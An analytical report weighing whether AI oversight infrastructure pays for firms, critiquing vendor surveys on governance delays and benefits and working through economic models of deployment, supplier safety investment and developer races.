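# Is AI Oversight a Competitive Advantage or a Cost? What the Evidence Shows

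## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Oversight infrastructure is the set of tools, staff and procedures that a firm uses to test, monitor, approve, limit and stop its AI systems. The firm may build AI models itself or, much more often, pay for access to another company's model and use it to answer customers, write code or process claims. Consultancies, software vendors and some governments argue that oversight speeds up the use of AI and makes firms money. Many people who work under it see it as a source of delay, and economists have long had reason to expect firms to invest too little in it.

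Most of this infrastructure is mundane. Before release, a team tests the system, often by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Once the system is running, software logs each request, answer and action so that people can later work out what happened. Access limits restrict which data the system can read, which actions it can take and who can use it. A person must approve some actions, such as any payment above a set amount. An incident process specifies who is notified when something goes wrong and who may switch the system off. An oversight committee often supervises all of this. Andy Bayiates, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, describes one that brings together IT, legal, compliance and business leaders to set policies, monitor performance and handle escalations.

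How much oversight a project faces usually depends on how risky it looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, summarises the framework of the chip maker NVIDIA, which scores each model's risk from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2, the engineers document their test results and carry on. At 4, a business unit leader has to approve a detailed risk assessment, and at 5 an independent committee does. The review delay, meaning the time a project or action waits for approval, testing or assessment, can therefore be negligible for one project and long for another at the same firm under the same rules.

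### Why each side believes what it does

Advocates start with the expense of fixing mistakes late. SAS (2025), which sells analytics software, argues that clear rules end prolonged internal debates about whether to ship and help teams catch faults in development rather than in production, where fixing them can require an expensive rebuild. Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems, similarly argues that if a team records from the first day who owns a project, what data it uses and whether anyone has tested it for bias, those questions will not come as surprises in the final review.

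Another argument is that oversight builds trust. PwC's *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* argues that safeguards make employees more willing to adopt a system and consumers more willing to rely on it. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise argues that assurance, which means showing that a system is trustworthy and works as intended, builds confidence, and that confidence drives adoption. A US House panel heard a version of this argument in September 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*.

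None of this is silly, and the mechanisms are easy to picture. But so are the costs. Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, describes a survey of IT and security leaders in which 82.9% of organisations had seen security or compliance reviews delay an AI project before it reached production. More than two thirds of the delayed projects stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30% for four months or longer. Firms lose features as well as time: 81.6% had deployed AI in a reduced form, for instance with less access to data or less freedom to act. And somebody has to staff the process. More than half of organisations, 56%, are hiring AI ethics and compliance experts, a figure that SAS counts as a hidden competitive advantage and that a finance director would count as payroll. (The delay survey is not neutral either. Protegrity, the company that published it,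 sells data protection and offers it as the remedy.)

People's actions under pressure are perhaps more telling than their complaints. Gonzalez's *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (2026) reports an EY survey in which 47% of AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy faster. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 98% of the 202 executives in the sample worked at firms with a formal governance policy. People seldom bypass a process that saves them time, but a process could save the firm time over a year and still delay an urgent launch.

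AI developers feel the cost too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told an interviewer that his company is under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work makes this pressure harder to bear (Fortune, 2026).

The two sides also focus on different effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the costs of governance are immediate and easy to attribute, while its benefits are largely avoided losses, such as breaches and fines. The income statement does not record avoided losses. In a 2024 PwC survey, executives' top reason for going without such measures was that they could not quantify the effects. A sceptical manager may therefore be underrating oversight, while an enthusiastic one can credit it with preventing any disaster that did not happen.

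### Four claims

"Oversight is a competitive advantage" can mean at least four things, and the marketing literature tends to slide from one to another within a paragraph:

1. Oversight makes a given project reach users sooner.
2. Oversight lets a firm deploy more projects.
3. Oversight raises the firm's profit.
4. Oversight gives the firm an edge over its rivals.

Suppose a bank wants to launch a customer-service agent, a program that uses a language model to answer questions about accounts and can refund small fees by itself. Building it takes four months. The bank has no set process for approving agents, so its legal, security and compliance departments argue about it for another five months. If the bank already had standard tests, logging and an approval committee, the tests and logging would add a month to the build, and the committee would take two months to decide. The agent would launch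 after seven months instead of nine, and the first claim would be true in this case.

However, the committee can hear only six cases a year. Before it existed, ten AI projects went live each year, most of them small ones that nobody had thought to question. Now six do, so the second claim is false. The reverse is also possible. A bank might take longer over each project and still deploy more of them, because logs and an off switch make it willing to let an agent handle refunds, which it would otherwise have refused.

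If the committee has enough staff to hear fifteen cases, deployments rise from ten to fifteen and the second claim holds. If the staff, software and testing cost $5 million a year and the five extra projects bring in $3 million, the third claim fails. If they bring in $8 million, the bank is $3 million better off and the third claim also holds.

That still leaves the fourth. A competitive advantage is a gain relative to rivals, and it disappears if every rival can obtain the same thing at the same price. Any bank can buy oversight software and hire compliance staff. Once they have all done so, oversight only keeps the bank from falling behind. Competition may even force the bank to pass most of the $3 million on to customers in lower fees.

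Much of the evidence that vendors offer for the fourth claim supports only the third. Sanders (2026), in *AI Governance*, a post for the governance vendor Credo AI, cites market research according to which 67% of enterprise buyers require proof of governance. If that is right, sellers without proof lose those sales, but the remaining sellers all have it, so it gives none of them an advantage over the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly calls demonstrable governance "the price of admission" to partnerships and approvals, which makes it a cost for every firm admitted. The argument in Tech Policy Press that firms that stand out as trustworthy do better in procurement comes closer to showing a competitive advantage. That advantage will last only if the trust rests on something rivals cannot quickly copy, such as a long record without serious failures.

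### Who gets the benefit

The private return on a safety measure is what it earns or saves the firm that pays for it. The social return also includes the gains and losses to everyone else, which are called externalities.

Suppose the bank's agent can change the phone number on an account, which a thief could exploit. The bank considers having an employee call the customer back before each change. The calls would cost $1 million a year. They would save the bank $400,000 in complaints and investigations, and save its customers $2 million in thefts that the bank does not have to reimburse. The bank would lose $600,000 a year, but the bank and its customers together would gain $1.4 million. A bank that looks only at its own finances will correctly conclude that the calls lose money, and will not make them. If a new law made the bank reimburse the thefts, the same calls would save it a net $1.4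 million a year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure and gives a harsher example. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition can weaken it further, because a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

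Private and social returns can differ when a firm's choices affect its business partners, as well as when they affect strangers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several travel agencies that use the same AI model for customer service and suffer when it does something like giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The model's supplier may spend too little on safety because the agencies do not pay it for all the benefit they get. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise their combined profit, because part of what each gains comes out of the others' sales. A safety measure can therefore raise one firm's profit without raising its industry's.

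### What would have happened anyway

Each of the four claims is causal, so it depends on what would have happened to the same firm without the oversight, which nobody can observe directly. Much of the public disagreement comes from leaving this counterfactual unstated. The bank's seven months are fast compared with nine months of improvised argument, but slow compared with the four months it would take with no review. An advocate making the first comparison and a critic making the second can both be right about the same committee.

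To estimate how a firm would have done without oversight, the usual method is to look at a firm that did not adopt it. This works badly when the two firms already differed before adoption, because people can mistake that difference for a result of oversight. This problem is called a selection effect. For example, well-run firms with large budgets and tidy data probably buy more oversight, but they would probably deploy more AI even without it.

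Workplace wellness programmes show how large the error can be. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019), Jones, Molitor and Reif studied a programme they set up at the University of Illinois, with health screening, a questionnaire and weekly activities. They randomly chose 3,300 of the 4,834 employees enrolled in the study to be offered the programme, and excluded the other 1,534. Among employees offered the programme, those who completed the screening and questionnaire spent $104 a month less on medical care than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for many other differences. Most earlier studies had made similar comparisons and found similar savings. An analysis based on the random assignment instead estimated that the programme increased spending by $52 a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differed because healthier employees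 had chosen to take part. In the year before the programme began, future participants already spent $1,384 less than the others, or about $115 a month. Jones and colleagues could rule out 84% of 112 earlier estimates of such programmes' effects on medical spending and absence. A second randomised trial also found no effect on health or costs, according to J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health and employment-related outcomes*.

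This precedent is worrying because the adjusted comparison was careful and used far better data on each person than anyone has on firms that buy AI oversight. Similar comparisons are common in data security. In an IBM survey of 604 organisations, those that used security AI and automation extensively reported breach costs $2.22 million lower (the global average was $4.88 million). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes these figures in the economic case for governance, and rightly adds that they are associations, not causal estimates.

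Reverse causation, in which heavy deployment leads firms to buy oversight, is a separate problem. A bank running forty agents needs a system to track them and a bank running one does not, so the bank with the tracking system will be the one that deploys more AI. When Dataiku writes of governance that "produces the 12x multiplier", it treats a twelvefold difference in deployment between users and non-users of governance tools as an effect of the tools.

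### Ranking the evidence

Evaluators of public policy use a scale to rank studies by how well they deal with these problems. *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, in the version used by the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, runs from 1 to 5. A study scores 1 if it only compares adopters with non-adopters, or before with after, and 2 if it adds adequate statistical controls. Level 3 requires both a before-and-after measurement and a plausibly similar comparison group. Level 4 requires that something close to chance decided who got the treatment, and level 5 requires explicit randomisation. The Centre, a British body that reviews evaluations of local growth policy, keeps only studies that could score 3 or more.

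The evidence on AI oversight and its historical parallels comes in six forms, which fall roughly as follows, strongest first:

| Design | What it compares | What it can show about cause | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People, teams or firms that chance assigned to have the measure or not | The effect of the measure in that setting | 5 |
| Change in law | Those under a new rule and those outside it, before and after | The effect, if both groups would otherwise have moved alike | 3 or 4 |
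| Usage records (data that a software platform logs automatically about its customers) | Customers who use a feature and customers who do not | A reliable association, seldom its cause | 1 or 2; 3 if followed over time with a good comparison group |
| Case history | One firm or industry over time | The order of events and a likely mechanism, not the size of an effect | 1 |
| Survey | Answers from managers | What managers believe, and which answers go together | 1 or 2 |
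| Economic model | Outcomes under different assumptions | What follows if the assumptions hold | None |

Some of these placings are debatable, and the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth concedes that ranking individual studies is not an exact science. Usage records rank above surveys because survey respondents can misremember or flatter themselves, though both sources suffer from the same selection problem. Case histories also rank above surveys because dated events can at least show which came first, which addresses reverse causation. Models have no level because they contain no observed outcome to score, and the *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) lists impact modelling as unscoreable. Models can still help investigators decide where to look by working out when a safety measure should bring a net benefit.

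Weak designs also tend to overstate benefits. In a post on the founding of the What Works Centre, the Spatial Economics Research Centre observed that less careful evaluations are more likely to find large positive effects, while careful studies have trouble detecting much effect. The wellness trials fit that pattern. A very large benefit from a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters is therefore a reason for more suspicion.

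Randomised experiments, at the top of the table, are also limited in what they can test. A researcher can randomise which programmers get an automatic code checker, or which conversations pass through a filter, and measure the result within weeks. Profit over several years is much harder to study that way, and nobody is going to randomise which frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) get a safety department.

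## What economic models predict

Three economic models cover much of the question of when oversight should be worthwhile. One describes a firm deciding how widely to use AI, another describes an AI model supplier with several competing customers, and the third describes AI developers racing to be first. Their predictions differ a lot, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about who suffers when something goes wrong and whether being careful takes extra time.

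### A firm deciding how much AI to deploy

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a single firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it against intruders. The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is the breadth of deployment, θ is the capability of the AI system, and μ is the firm's organisational readiness, such as redesigned workflows. The first term is what the AI produces. The second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster than deployment. The third is the expected loss from security breaches, which is the probability that an attack succeeds, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage from a successful attack, λαθ. The last term, d, is spending on active defence, such as monitoring and incident response.

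The important term is λ, the severity of loss, which depends on how well the firm limits what its AI systems can reach and how far a breach can spread. Choi calls the slow work of lowering λ "governance". Oversight infrastructure is therefore split between λ (access limits) and d (monitoring and incident response). Approval committees and testing before release have no obvious place in the formula.

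In this model, damage rises with capability because firms tend to give more capable systems more data and more freedom to act. Choi claims only that this holds in some firms. He cites a survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but concedes that such surveys do not show that more capable systems get more access.

To find the best deployment, first hold α fixed and choose d. One more unit of defence reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)², and the firm should keep spending until that saving falls to one unit. This happens at d = α(√(λθ) − 1). If λθ is below 1, even the first unit of defence saves less than it costs, so the firm buys none. With the best d in place, breaches and defence together cost (2√(λθ) − 1)α. Subtracting that from the first two terms and maximising over α gives

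- α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) when λθ is at least 1
- α = θ + μ − λθ when λθ is at most 1

In both cases, profit at the best deployment is α²/2.

A firm with θ = 4 and μ = 2 deploys 3 and earns 4.5 when λ = 1. If better governance cuts λ to 0.25, the firm deploys 5 and earns 12.5. The improvement is therefore worthwhile for this firm only if it costs less than 8, the increase in earnings.

In this example, only a quarter of that 8 comes from wider deployment, the benefit that advocates like to advertise. If the firm cut λ but kept deployment at 3, its profit would still rise to 10.5, because breaches would do less damage and it could stop paying for active defence. Wider deployment adds the remaining 2.

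Making half the cut in λ also brings less than half the gain in profit. The first half adds about 2.9 and the second half about 5.1. A firm that tries a little governance and finds the results disappointing could therefore be wrong to stop there, although this pattern depends on the formula Choi chose.

Outsiders gain much less than the firm. Suppose each breach costs the firm's customers as much as it costs the firm. The cut in λ reduces the damage per unit of deployment by three quarters, but the customers' expected loss falls only from 6 to 5 because the firm deploys more and drops its active defence, an example of risk compensation.

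#### When a better system makes things worse

The same formula implies that a firm may deploy less AI and earn less when its system becomes more capable, which Choi calls the deployment paradox. Suppose a firm is well prepared to use AI but bad at containing it, with μ = 10 and λ = 9. With a system of capability 1, it deploys 6 and earns 18. With a system of capability 4, it deploys 3 and earns 4.5, because the upgrade makes each unit of deployment more productive by 3 but raises the cost of breaches and defence by 6.

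This happens whenever λ exceeds both 1 and θ. In the example, deployment falls until capability reaches 9 and does not return to 6 until capability reaches 25. Until then, the firm is right to keep its old system. If it first cut λ to 1, it would deploy 10 with the old system and 11 with the new one, so upgrading would make sense.

This is probably the best theoretical argument that governance enables deployment. But it is fairly fragile, because the paradox disappears if the firm can limit the stronger system to the access the weaker one had.

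Choi illustrates the model with IBM's figures on breach costs, setting λ to 1 for the global average. That puts retail at 0.71 and healthcare at 2.00. With θ and μ both at 2, a retailer deploys 2.62 and a healthcare firm 1.00, compared with 4 without breach risk. The ranking is reasonable, but the deployment levels mean little. The paradox can only occur when λ is above 1, so setting the average to 1 limits it by assumption to industries with above-average breach costs. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on this choice and does not present the numbers as estimates.

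#### The price of governance, and the wait

In the worked example, governance is worthwhile only if it costs less than 8. The main model does not include this cost, because Choi treats λ as inherited from years of past decisions. An appendix adds a cost of kI²/2, where I is the reduction in λ and k measures how hard the organisation is to change. Cutting λ from 1 to 0.25 would then cost about 0.28k, and would pay if k were below about 28. If k is large enough, a firm can rationally remain in the paradox, carrying what Choi calls "rational security debt". He does not estimate k for any firm, so the model provides a way to compare the benefit of governance with its cost but does not establish which is larger.

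Choi's model leaves out review delay. It has a single period, and Choi comes closest to the subject in remarking that business units may resist access restrictions that slow their work. Adding a delay by hand shows how much it could matter. Suppose the AI system is useful for twelve months before something better replaces it, profit arrives evenly over those months, and governance costs 5. If governance takes no time, the firm earns 12.5 − 5 = 7.5, compared with 4.5 without governance. If reviews hold up the launch by four months, it earns 8.3 − 5 = 3.3, which is less than it would earn without governance. The break-even delay is just under three months, and many of the delayed projects in the Protegrity survey waited longer than that.

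The model also does not include competition between firms, which Choi notes might push them to adopt a powerful system even when each would be better off waiting.

### A supplier and its competing customers

Tsoy's model includes competing firms. In the example of travel agencies that all use one company's AI model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, chooses how much further safety training to pay for, and decides how much to sell. Accidents cost the agencies money through penalties or lost reputation, but cost the provider nothing directly. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

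An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, but part of its gain comes out of its rivals' profits. By Tsoy's formulas, when five agencies sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), an agency's rivals together lose 57 cents of profit for every dollar it gains by lowering its costs. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, each agency will aim for about 53% more data than would maximise the five agencies' combined profit.

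Because all five do this, each earns less than it would if they had agreed to spend less, so the spending is excessive for the agencies' owners. But if consumers' gains from the cheaper service also count, the same five agencies spend about 3% too little. By this wider measure, agencies spend too much only when there are eight or more of them. More competition also doesn't always increase safety, because each new agency takes sales from the others, which leaves each with fewer accidents to prevent and a lower return on preventing them.

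The provider tends to spend too little. For example, a further round of safety training might cost it $4 million and save each of the five agencies $1 million of training they would otherwise do themselves. Together, the provider and the agencies would be $1 million better off. But if they split the savings evenly when they negotiate fees, the provider recovers only $2.5 million, so it skips the training. The agencies would be willing to fund it jointly, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has already decided.

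A minimum standard requiring the provider to do the extra training could fix this. The agencies would be $2.5 million better off and the provider $1.5 million worse off, so combined profit would rise by $1 million, but the provider would have reason to lobby against the rule. The chatbots would be no safer, because the provider's extra training would only replace training the agencies had been doing themselves. In Tsoy's model, a moderate standard for the provider always raises industry profit as long as the agencies still do some training.

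A stricter standard for the provider makes the chatbots safer once its training exceeds what the agencies would have done on their own. It also eventually reduces profits, and a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Standards for the agencies themselves have no effect if set below what the agencies already spend. Above that level, they can prompt the provider to invest more, but they also increase spending that is already too high for the industry as a whole, and some agencies may give up on AI.

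A law that moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider charges higher fees to make up for it. Adding new liability does raise spending on safety, provided that training can prevent the accidents it covers. If training mostly cannot prevent them, the added liability makes the business smaller and less able to pay for safety.

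Tsoy assumes that safety training never makes the AI model less useful, and includes no cost of waiting for it. He also excludes catastrophic risk. His economic model covers modest errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. It fits bad advice about a cancelled booking quite well, but not a disaster that bankrupts the provider or harms people who never dealt with any of the agencies.

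### Developers racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

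A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, R (μ in the original). If R is large, capability mostly decides the race, and cutting corners helps only a little.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/R. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/R. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes it more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = R/(en), or full safety if R is at least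 en. With two teams, R = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and e = 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety just under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the runner-up could win only by giving up safety entirely. In general, the leader's safety is its margin divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

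The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when R = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually raise the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With R = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others. People may behave a bit like this too. In the laboratory race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player's position and the rival's behaviour both influenced whether the player chose unsafe development. This finding comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs to be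 replicated.

Information about rivals increases the danger because it lets teams work out when skipping safety precautions will decide the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must hurry, while a team without that information has to base its decision on the average case.

Firms could change enmity by contract more easily than the other factors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of its prize. If the winner gives half to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. For the five teams in the table, with all capabilities known, that lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. The pledge reduces the risk by less if the teams care less about the causes, and it works only if they believe that a winner with enormous power would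 honour it.

#### What changes when rivals can respond

The 2013 model assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once. It also assumes that no customer pays for safety, no regulator fines anyone, and safety always slows a team down. Later models relax the first assumption and show that the conclusion about information depends on it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster is low, both race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is pacing, in which the leader pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Openness about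 capabilities therefore helps in this model, but it was harmful in the earlier one, where a team could use the information only to adjust its own safety.

More openness is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, shows that if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster. But when firms only partly trust each other, noticing a stop somewhat faster can backfire, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

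*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they compete, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the other two figures are the model's results. The figures are still useful for comparing policies. If all three developers keep racing but raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 53.6%. One developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because its rivals only partly slow down.

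### When safety pays

None of the three main models can test the claim that oversight gets projects to users sooner. Choi and Tsoy leave out waiting time, and Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always costs speed. For the firm's own return, the conditions are as follows:

| Who pays for safety | It pays if | It is likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| A firm deploying AI | Governance costs less than half the difference between the squares of deployment after and before | The organisation is hard to change, or reviews take months |
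| A business whose rivals use the same AI model | The next dollar of safety training saves more than a dollar in accident costs and lost sales | Accidents mostly hurt other people |
| The provider of that model | Its share of its customers' combined savings exceeds the cost | It has few customers or little bargaining power |
| A developer in a race where all capabilities are known | Its lead over the runner-up is at least as large as e (for full safety) | Rivals are close and losing is nearly as bad as disaster |

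A frontier developer belongs in both of the last two rows because it sells to businesses that will pay something for fewer everyday errors and competes with other developers to be first. If the models are roughly right, it should be fairly willing to fix faults its customers notice, but much less willing to accept months of delay to prevent a disaster when no customer is paying it to do so.

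## What executive surveys report, and how they are made

Economic models can show when oversight should be profitable, but most of the figures in circulation come from asking executives whether it is. Their answers seem to conflict. In some surveys, firms with more oversight report more growth and savings from AI, while in others, most firms complain that oversight has delayed their AI projects. Nearly all of these surveys come from companies that sell help with AI governance, and their headline figures are much weaker evidence than they appear.

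### The favourable results

In the summer of 2025, the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries. All of them had some responsibility for AI at an organisation with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. According to EY (2025), 54% said AI had improved their revenue growth and 48% said it had improved cost savings. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings.

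Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, reported a more dramatic result from a smaller sample. In May and June 2025 it surveyed 360 people at organisations with at least 250 employees, in every industry except IT software. Organisations that regularly assessed their AI systems' performance and compliance were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI. The text of the announcement doesn't give the share of either group that got high value, so "three times" could mean 90% against 30%, or 6% against 2%.

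In the third survey, published in December 2026, EY and the research firm Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior leaders in business and government whether they could monitor their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them. EY says an organisation has an "agentic chain of control" if it can do all three for most or all of its agents. Only 6% of respondents, or about 105, had one, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Of those, 64% named time or cost savings on individual tasks as a leading benefit, compared with 39% of the others.

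EY (2026) described this in a headline as organisations being "more likely to report greater savings". If EconoTimes describes the question correctly, the headline overstates the result, because an executive whose agents saved only a few hours and brought no other benefit would also name savings as a leading benefit.

The same survey also reported, less prominently, that 54% of leaders with the full set of controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without a person's prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Controls may let firms hand more work to AI, as in Choi's model, but leaders who are enthusiastic about agents may also buy more of everything that goes with them, including controls.

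### What "34% more likely" means

A relative figure like 34% sounds large partly because it hides the two percentages it compares. These are fairly easy to recover. Call the share of firms with monitoring m, and the share of unmonitored firms reporting revenue growth p. The monitored firms then report it at a rate of 1.34p, and the two groups together must average 54%:

(1 − m)p + m × 1.34p = 0.54

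If 60% of firms had monitoring, p is about 45%, and the figure for monitored firms is about 60%. The share of firms with monitoring is an assumption, but the gap stays between 14 and 17 percentage points when it changes. If only 30% had monitoring, the figures would be 66% for monitored firms and 49% for the rest, and if 90% did, they would be 55% and 41%. For cost savings, the same method gives about 57% for monitored firms and 35% for the rest.

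So about 60 in every 100 monitored firms reported revenue growth from AI, compared with about 45 in every 100 unmonitored firms. With 975 respondents, this substantial gap is too large to be a fluke of sampling. It may be somewhat inflated, though, because when analysts search many pairings and publish the most striking, the published links tend to be exaggerated. EY asked about ten oversight measures and at least six kinds of benefit, which makes at least sixty possible pairings. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* explains that the link emerged "when we dug deeper into the data", and singles out two of the measures and three of the benefits.

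The claim also became stronger as it was repeated. In announcing the British results, EY (2025) wrote that firms with an oversight committee "reported 35% more revenue growth". That would mean, for example, growing by 5.4% a year where another firm grew by 4%. But two sentences in the same announcement describe executives who were more likely to report an improvement of any size, which measures how often they reported improvement, not how large it was.

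Even when read correctly, the British figure is uncertain because it comes from 100 respondents, half of whom reported revenue growth from AI. If about 65 of them had a committee, roughly in line with the global figures, about 55% of firms with a committee and 41% of those without one reported growth. The margin of error on that 14-point gap is about 20 points, so there may be no real difference.

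Matthew Ringelheim of EY added in the British announcement that companies that see responsible AI as an advantage will "accelerate speed to market". *The Data Behind Trust*, by the compliance software vendor Truyo, cites EY's revenue and savings figures to support its claim that firms with monitoring "ship faster", but those figures do not measure how long a project takes to launch.

### The surveys that found delay

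In June and July 2026, OneTrust, which sells governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers in eight markets, all at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue. EconoTimes reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year. A third had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools did not arrive quickly enough.

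The words "at least one" make the 96% figure less alarming than it looks. If governance slows one project in ten at random, a firm running 30 projects has a 96% chance of having at least one slowed. "Complicated" could also mean something as minor as an extra form.

Protegrity's survey, in which 82.9% of organisations had seen reviews delay AI projects, is more useful because it also recorded how long the delays lasted. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports the answers of 152 IT and security leaders whom the research firm EMA surveyed in April 2026. The published figures for length of delay cover only the 126 who had seen delays. As a share of all 152 organisations, 55% had waited at least a month and 24% at least four months.

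These are shares of organisations, not of projects. Steffen overlooks this when he writes that AI projects face "a 66.7% probability of month-plus delays". The 66.7% is the share of organisations, among those with any delay, that reported a delay of a month or longer. A firm with one of its twenty projects delayed that long counts the same as a firm with all twenty delayed.

IBM's Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. EconoTimes reports that 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their governance, and only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy. EconoTimes also reports that in another IBM survey, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI.

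EY (2026) similarly announced in September that AI was outpacing oversight, after a poll of 202 AI decision-makers at large listed US companies. This is the poll in which 47% knew of a bypassed governance process, and it also contains one of the few findings on what waiting for a review achieves. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This suggests that the reviews are more than a formality, but whether they are worth the wait depends on how serious the problems were, which the 92% figure doesn't show.

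### Two findings, one pitch

The vendor surveys include two smaller ones. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* is based on a survey of 200 technical staff and leaders, and MarTech Series' *81% of Enterprises Report AI Initiatives Delayed, Scaled Back, or Abandoned* covers a survey of 228 executives by the data company Transcend.

| Sponsor | What it reports | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
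| EY | Firms that monitor AI gain more from it; many firms bypass their own process | Consulting and assurance, including for AI |
| Gartner | Firms that assess AI regularly get more value | Research and advice, including a guide to governance platforms |
| OneTrust | Governance slowed or complicated AI at 96% of firms | A governance platform |
| Protegrity | Reviews delayed AI at 82.9% of firms | Data protection software |
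| IBM | Adoption is outpacing governance | Governance software, among much else |
| Zapier | Governance is "the biggest barrier" to AI across the organisation | Software that automates workflows |
| Transcend | 81% of firms delayed, cut back or dropped AI work over data and governance gaps | A platform that determines which data a firm may use |

A survey's sponsor can sell the same product by reporting that governance slows companies down or that it speeds them up. In both cases, the pitch is that the customer's existing governance is slow, manual and fragmented, and that the sponsor's kind is fast. Zapier blames manual reviews and centralised approval boards. In Protegrity (2026), a company executive says that security, governance and compliance "can either accelerate AI adoption or slow it dramatically". EY's *Know Your AI* (2023), the page for its AI accountability service, promises that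 clients will "move faster".

*The AI proof gap* (2026), a survey of 950 business leaders by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, presents AI oversight as both an advantage and a cost on the same page. It quotes a managing partner who says that leaders who invested in governance "are moving faster", and it reports that 46% of respondents named governance and compliance failures as a leading cause of disappointing AI results. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* describes the same 46% as having named governance or compliance "barriers". The word "failures" suggests that firms had too little governance, while "barriers" suggests that they had too much or the wrong kind, but the recommended remedy in both cases is better governance.

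The pitch may still be true, since a set process can be quicker than improvised argument. Testing it would require comparing firms' waiting times before and after they bought the kind of oversight the sponsor sells, and the figures above include no such comparison.

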